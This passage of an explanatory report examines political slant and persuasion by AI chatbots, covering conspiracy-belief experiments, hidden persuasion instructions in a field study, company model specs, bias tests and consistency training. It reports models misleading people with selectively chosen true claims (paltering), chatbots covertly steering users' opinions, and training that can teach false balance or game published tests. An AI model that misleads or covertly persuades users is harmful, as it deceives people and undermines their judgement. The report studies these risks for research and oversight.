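The averages also hide a lot of resistance. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, belief after the standard conversation still averaged 65.9 out of 100, and only 23% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on an analysis of transcripts from the 2024 study, in which the people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle et al. argue that ratings before and after a conversation don't capture how people interpret the chatbot, and that researchers should check whether it strengthens the beliefs of those who resist.

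### The same method works for falsehoods

If facts tailored to a person's reasons can correct a false belief, the same technique might also create one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. People found the model about equally unbiased in both cases, but rated its arguments stronger when it promoted the theory.

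The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. It still reduced belief about as much, by 11.0 points, but when told to argue for the theories, it raised belief by only 4.6 points. In 15% of those conversations it didn't really argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead.

Truthfulness training seems to help, but the remaining 4.6 points are a problem. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of its usual effect, mostly by using true claims out of context or combining them suggestively. This is called *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, so a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct.

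An accuracy rule would probably do even less to prevent slant on contested political questions. About 91% of the conspiracy theories in the study were false, so a model limited to true claims soon ran short of support for them. But the answers about jobs and pay in the earlier example used only true claims, and a chatbot could supply dozens more for either side of the minimum-wage debate. Because facts persuade people, a well-informed chatbot that presents them selectively may spread a slant very effectively.

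Some results from the experiments are also reassuring. After a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But a slanted selection of facts is harder to correct, because someone first has to notice what the model left out. People were also much more willing to post against a theory after a model had argued against it than to post in favour of one after a model had promoted it. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88 to 97%.

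### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Laboratory experiments pay people to discuss one political subject and usually measure their opinions minutes later. Outside the laboratory, people can change the subject or hear the other side from a friend. To find out how much difference this makes, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The instruction stayed in place for eight weeks. Other people used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

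The table shows the effects in standard deviations, which measure a change against how widely people's opinions vary.

| | Effect on opinion | Effect on support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and the one-point change in support could easily be due to chance. One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned. But even among those who received the arguments, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. A few sentences in a conversation about something else may not persuade people much. People also rated the modified chatbot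 as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

However, slipping basic income into a chat about household budgets is different from giving a slanted answer to someone who asks about immigration. A side experiment in the same study is closer to the second case. The researchers had people discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slanted answer has a noticeable effect when people raise the subject, although the researchers told them to raise it.

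People seldom bring up politics with AI on their own. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. Those who do bring up politics are probably more interested in it than most, and their opinions tend to be harder to change. But the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company that trained a model to persuade could probably achieve more. AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing a real petition, though again in conversations the researchers had arranged.

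### A small tilt in the same direction

Even a small effect could decide a close election. Suppose that one million people vote, that 10% of them use AI to decide whom to vote for, and that a shared tilt in the chatbots' answers makes a net 1 in 100 of those users switch from one candidate to the other. That is 1,000 people. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points:

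change in margin = 2 × share of voters who use AI × share of users who switch

The 10% matches AP-NORC's figure, which includes people who only planned to use AI this way. The 1 in 100 is a guess. At 1 in 1,000, the margin would change by 0.02 points, and at 1 in 20, by 1 point. Most elections aren't close enough for 0.2 points to matter, but some are. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million.

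The result also depends on whether the chatbots lean the same way. If ten equally popular chatbots each had a tilt of this size in a random direction, the tilts would partly cancel out, and the margin would typically change by about 630 votes (2,000 divided by the square root of 10) instead of 2,000. But in most tests, the leading models lean the same way by American standards. Newspapers and television channels are often much more slanted, but in different directions, and their audiences usually know it. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may find the same slant in both and take the agreement as confirmation.

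The calculation leaves out what people would have used instead. A voter who would have watched a fiercely partisan channel may get a more balanced picture from a slightly slanted chatbot. Some people will also switch because a chatbot told them something true and relevant, which shouldn't count as harm. Small effects also may not build up over time. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the hidden persuasion grew stronger over eight weeks, but no experiment has yet followed people through years of using the same chatbot.

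## Which methods reduce slant without losing accuracy?

Several methods reduce slant on tests, and retraining a model to treat both sides alike has had some of the largest measured effects. But hardly any studies have checked whether answers stay accurate when slant falls, which matters because a model can learn to sound balanced without learning what the evidence supports.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

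OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats settled facts and disputed values differently. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should stress the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and views without taking a side. However, it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

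Many political questions mix facts and values. For these, OpenAI wants answers to give the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards can conflict, because a popular view may have little evidence behind it, and OpenAI doesn't say which should count for more. It rejects "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

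One of OpenAI's approved sample answers, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, shows how difficult this is. It has one paragraph on benefits and one on drawbacks, including the risk that rich people will move their money abroad. The answer is balanced, but it omits how large any of these effects might be, so readers can't tell whether capital flight is a serious problem or a minor one.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document organised around five values, two of which bear on politics. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "honesty and transparency" includes being truthful about uncertainty, and "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The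 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he calls them "philosophically and practically similar", so the approach to politics has probably not changed much. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which makes them poor guides to hard cases.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to check. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) summarises the constitution's principle on politics as treating different viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. An earlier Anthropic post, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), states more specifically that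 Claude should stay accurate on every topic, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

Both companies therefore want balance on open questions and plain answers on settled ones, much as Hand recommends for teachers. But in both cases the model has to decide which questions are settled. Its training will influence that decision, so curator bias can return even if the rules are fair.

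The rules are also limited because both companies let developers who build products on their models change the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

Models don't always follow the rules either. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover everything from writing style to dangerous requests, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle politics. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Model Spec.

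### How the two companies test for bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the angry conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A grading model looks for five kinds of bias:

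- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side when several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). A 30% fall from 0.1 is only 0.03, but the grading is strict, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

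OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses were political, as 5.75% of Claude's conversations are, up to 1 in 575 political answers would show signs of bias. In the replication of *The Washington Post*'s test, by contrast, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least slightly left of centre. The models and questions were different, but the gap is so large that the two tests probably also used very different standards for bias.

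OpenAI wrote the questions, the reference answers and the grading instructions, and used GPT-5 as the grader, so the test measures how well OpenAI's models meet OpenAI's own standard. The test also leaves out web search, so a version of ChatGPT that often cited partisan sites posing as local news, as NewsGuard and NPR found, could still get an excellent score.

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to opposing requests, such as one to defend the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one to defend the Republicans'. A grader judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, analysis and jokes.

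| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models score this close to the top, so the test can identify a poor model but is little help in finding the best of the good ones.

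The comparison between companies isn't entirely fair either. Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This makes it unlikely that Claude was simply favouring itself, but the models may also agree because they have learned similar ideas of what a balanced answer looks like.

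### Equal treatment can mislead

Suppose one person asks a chatbot to argue that the 2017 US tax cut paid for itself, and another asks it to argue the opposite. The evidence favours the second position. In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that economic growth would recover less than half of the lost revenue. The chatbot writes three confident paragraphs for each person. It tells the first that federal revenue reached a record in 2022, which is true in dollars, without mentioning inflation or the recovery from the pandemic. The second person gets the Budget Office's estimate.

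Both people got the same amount of help, so this pair of answers would score very well on a test of even-handedness. But the first person got a plausible argument for a claim that is probably false, and no warning about that.

A more honest chatbot would make the best case for the claim and add that the main official estimate contradicts it. This could lower its score, because Anthropic's grader checks for similar depth and strength of evidence in both answers, and here the evidence isn't equally strong. Training a model only to do well on this test might therefore teach it false balance. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate, but the test doesn't measure accuracy.

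*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025) argues that if people move towards Joe Biden after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot isn't necessarily biased, because they may have heard a better argument. The change is unacceptable if the chatbot manipulated them, for instance by omitting key information. This is a better standard than equal treatment alone, but testers have to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

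### Rewarding character traits

Anthropic tries to make Claude even-handed partly through *character training*, which rewards answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In the method Anthropic described in 2024, Claude writes many messages that users might send on subjects where a trait matters, then writes several replies to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings and uses its scores to train Claude.

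Replacing human raters' preferences with a written description that anyone can criticise addresses the raters' bias. But Claude decides which reply best fits the description. If Claude already leans slightly left, it may judge that nobody could identify a slightly left-leaning reply as liberal or conservative.

Some of the traits could also make answers less accurate. One includes the line "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", which is reasonable when someone gives their view of abortion, but not when they believe the tax cut paid for itself. The same trait calls for objective data, which should help, but a model that learns to avoid challenging people may present the data so gently that they don't notice it contradicts their belief.

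The published scores don't show how much character training reduces slant, because Anthropic tested Claude with the training and the system prompt together and didn't compare it with a version that lacked either. *From Constitutions to Control* offers the closest evidence on whether such training reduces accuracy. Changing a reward model's values shifted chatbots' politics but left their scores on a general-knowledge test broadly stable. Such a test is a weak measure of accuracy on contested questions, though, because a model can get every fact right and still select facts unfairly.

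### Training for consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to train slant out of a model. Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The paper examines *covert political bias*, which is visible only by comparing a model's answers about opposing subjects. In the main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked to criticise it. It declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam when asked to criticise that religion, and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements.

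Phan and colleagues sort covert bias into seven categories, which cover 38 techniques. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Category | How it might look in answers about tax cuts |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Reporting record revenue but not inflation |
| Framing and emphasis | Opening with the deficit and leaving growth to the last line |
| Linguistic manipulation | Calling the same law "tax relief" or "a giveaway" |
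| Agency and causality | "Republicans ran up the debt", but "the debt rose" under Democrats |
| Sourcing and authority | "Economists" support one side and "lobbyists" the other |
| Rhetorical deflection | Answering a criticism of one party with a criticism of the other |
| Epistemic double standards | Demanding proof from one side and accepting guesses from the other |

The bias test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model has to argue both for and against each subject. The first measure, *Sentiment Consistency*, compares the two answers in a pair and falls when their rhetoric differs. The second, *Helpfulness Consistency*, rates how directly and fully each answer does what the user asked. Using both prevents a model from scoring well by hedging everything, which sounds balanced but is useless. It also helps detect a model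 that wholeheartedly argues whatever view the user requests but uses harsher rhetoric against one side.

The second measure has a misleading name, because it averages the helpfulness of separate answers without comparing them. If full help counts as 100% and partial help as 50%, a model that helps fully with every left-wing request and partially with every right-wing one scores 75%. So does a model that helps fully with half of each side's requests and partially with the rest. Anthropic's paired test is better at telling these two models apart.

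The training itself uses about 1,000 prompts, half for each measure. For the helpfulness half, a judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scores each answer from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a thoughtful and direct reply. The other half takes more preparation:

1. Gemini writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, to serve as *anchors*.
2. The model in training writes its own answers.
3. The judge places each answer on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right anchor), and also scores how helpful it is.
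4. The two results become a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

The reward for this half is a product:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying the balance and helpfulness scores stops the model from earning rewards for empty answers. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a perfectly balanced refusal gets 1 × 0 = 0, while a helpful answer with a slight slant might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Adding the scores would give the refusal 1, as much as a helpful answer with an extreme slant.

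Phan and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, and had a different model, GPT-5.5, judge the results.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

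The retrained model beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures, although a score of 61.5% still leaves plenty of uneven rhetoric. Its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test, whose prompts are quite different from the training prompts, also rose from 82% to 98%. The researchers report that the choice of judge didn't change the ranking of the models.

They also tried a much easier method, giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. Sentiment Consistency rose, but Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much, so instructions alone seem to have made Claude more cautious as well as more balanced.

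The main results include no test of whether the retrained model's claims were true. This is a serious gap because the training rewards answers halfway between two political positions, and the truth may not be halfway. On the tax cut, the midpoint between "it recovered all the lost revenue" and "it recovered none" is half, which is more than the Congressional Budget Office expected. Phan and colleagues argue that their method affects only positions contested between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone. That may be true for questions like whether vaccines cause autism, if neither anchor contradicts the consensus, but it is less plausible where one party disputes a well-supported estimate.

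The anchors can also introduce bias. If Gemini writes a mild left-wing anchor, one step from the centre, and an extreme right-wing one, three steps from it, the midpoint will be one step to the right. The researchers checked the anchors of several models before choosing Gemini's, but acknowledge that the trained model would learn to treat any remaining asymmetry as balanced. The choice of pairs can introduce bias too. The example about religion treats Islam as the left-wing counterpart of Christianity, though many Muslims are conservative. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so accurate criticisms of them shouldn't match exactly.

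Retraining also moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre, though this wasn't the aim. Phan and colleagues don't treat the centre as the right answer on every issue. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who study an issue before making recommendations.

### Giving more people a say

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot in an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Software sorted people into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers looked for rules that both groups supported, much as Community Notes does. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time.

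Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. In this training, a model takes the place of a human rater by comparing pairs of answers and picking the one that better fits a rule. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. The two models reflected similar political views, however, when the researchers compared their answers with American survey data.

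This is one of the few experiments to measure a form of both slant and accuracy, though it tested accuracy on mathematics problems rather than contested facts. It suggests that changing who writes the rules isn't enough to change a model's politics. Both models had learned from the same text, and a rule requiring balanced information leaves what counts as balanced up to the model. The search for agreement also removes the statements that divide people, so the constitution offers the least guidance on the subjects where political bias matters most.

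Developers could also recruit politically mixed raters, but the benefit is limited if training uses only the majority's choice. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. If 70% of raters are Democrats and the rest are Republicans, A wins with 65% of the vote. With equal numbers from each party, A still wins with 55%, so the training example is the same. To remove the tilt, developers would have to use only pairs where majorities of both parties prefer the same answer.

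That stricter rule can reduce accuracy. Suppose 95% of Democrats but only 40% of Republicans prefer an answer stating that Biden won the 2020 election to one calling the result disputed. The developer would discard the pair, and the model would learn nothing from it. Mixed raters are therefore better at judging wording and emphasis than at deciding what is true. The balanced panels in Allen and colleagues' experiment judged accuracy fairly well, but they were rating articles rather than training a model.

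OpenAI has asked a wider range of people for advice. *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) reports that the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum and was using them to improve its tests. Such sessions cost little and may reveal problems that staff have missed, but participants have no vote on what the company does about those problems.

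A cheaper way to add curators is to have several models check one another. If three models are each wrong on 10% of claims, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. If they all learned the same errors from the same web pages, the majority will still be wrong on 10%. A majority would also keep any slant the models share, and most leading models lean the same way. Adding a model with different politics would help only on subjects where it differs from the others.

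### Letting readers see the choices

Developers can also make slant easier to detect without removing it. Citing sources takes little effort, exposes the choices made during retrieval, and lets a reader check whether a page supports a claim. But citations don't reveal what an answer left out. The claim about record tax revenue, for example, could cite the US Treasury correctly and still omit relevant context. Good citations don't guarantee accurate answers either, as Claude's results in Forum AI's test showed. Forum AI graded errors, slant and sources in the same answers, but it didn't test whether requiring citations reduces errors or slant.

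A model can also state how confident it is, which shows how much weight it gives to evidence. This is useful only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. A model can be well calibrated overall and still be politically slanted. Suppose it gives 80% to each of 100 claims that please the left and 100 that please the right, and that 72 of the first group and 88 of the second are true. In total, 160 of the 200 claims are true, or exactly 80%, but the model is 8 points overconfident in the claims that please the left and 8 points underconfident in those that please the right. Checking calibration separately for each group would measure accuracy and slant at once. However, someone has to establish which claims are true, and readers may find an answer full of percentages tiresome.

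Publishing the rules exposes the choices of the people who write them. The law professor Yuval Shany considers Claude's constitution a real contribution to transparency, partly because it includes points that might embarrass Anthropic. But in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he also notes that many parts are broad principles rather than clear rules, and thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful. Readers can see that Anthropic wants equal rigour for all viewpoints, but not which training examples Anthropic rewarded as rigorous. Federal contract rules let US agencies ask vendors for some unpublished information, such as system prompts and bias test results.

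Outside audits can examine a model's finished answers, so they can catch bias from any stage, including the training text. Anthropic is working with three organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. It has also published its even-handedness test so that others can run it. When Phan and colleagues ran it, Grok 4.3 scored 53%, although Anthropic had given the older Grok 4 a score of 96%. The versions and possibly the settings differed, but a buyer who relied on the older score would have greatly overestimated how Grok 4.3 performed.

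Publishing a test also lets developers train for it. After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B scored higher on even-handedness than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it is a small model that knows much less than either. Phan and colleagues didn't train it on Anthropic's questions, but another company could. Auditors can prevent this by keeping some questions secret, but then nobody else can check whether those questions are fair. As a compromise, auditors could publish the old questions after each round and write new ones for the next, which reviewers from both parties would approve in advance. This costs more, and auditors would still need to check each answer for accuracy as well as balance.
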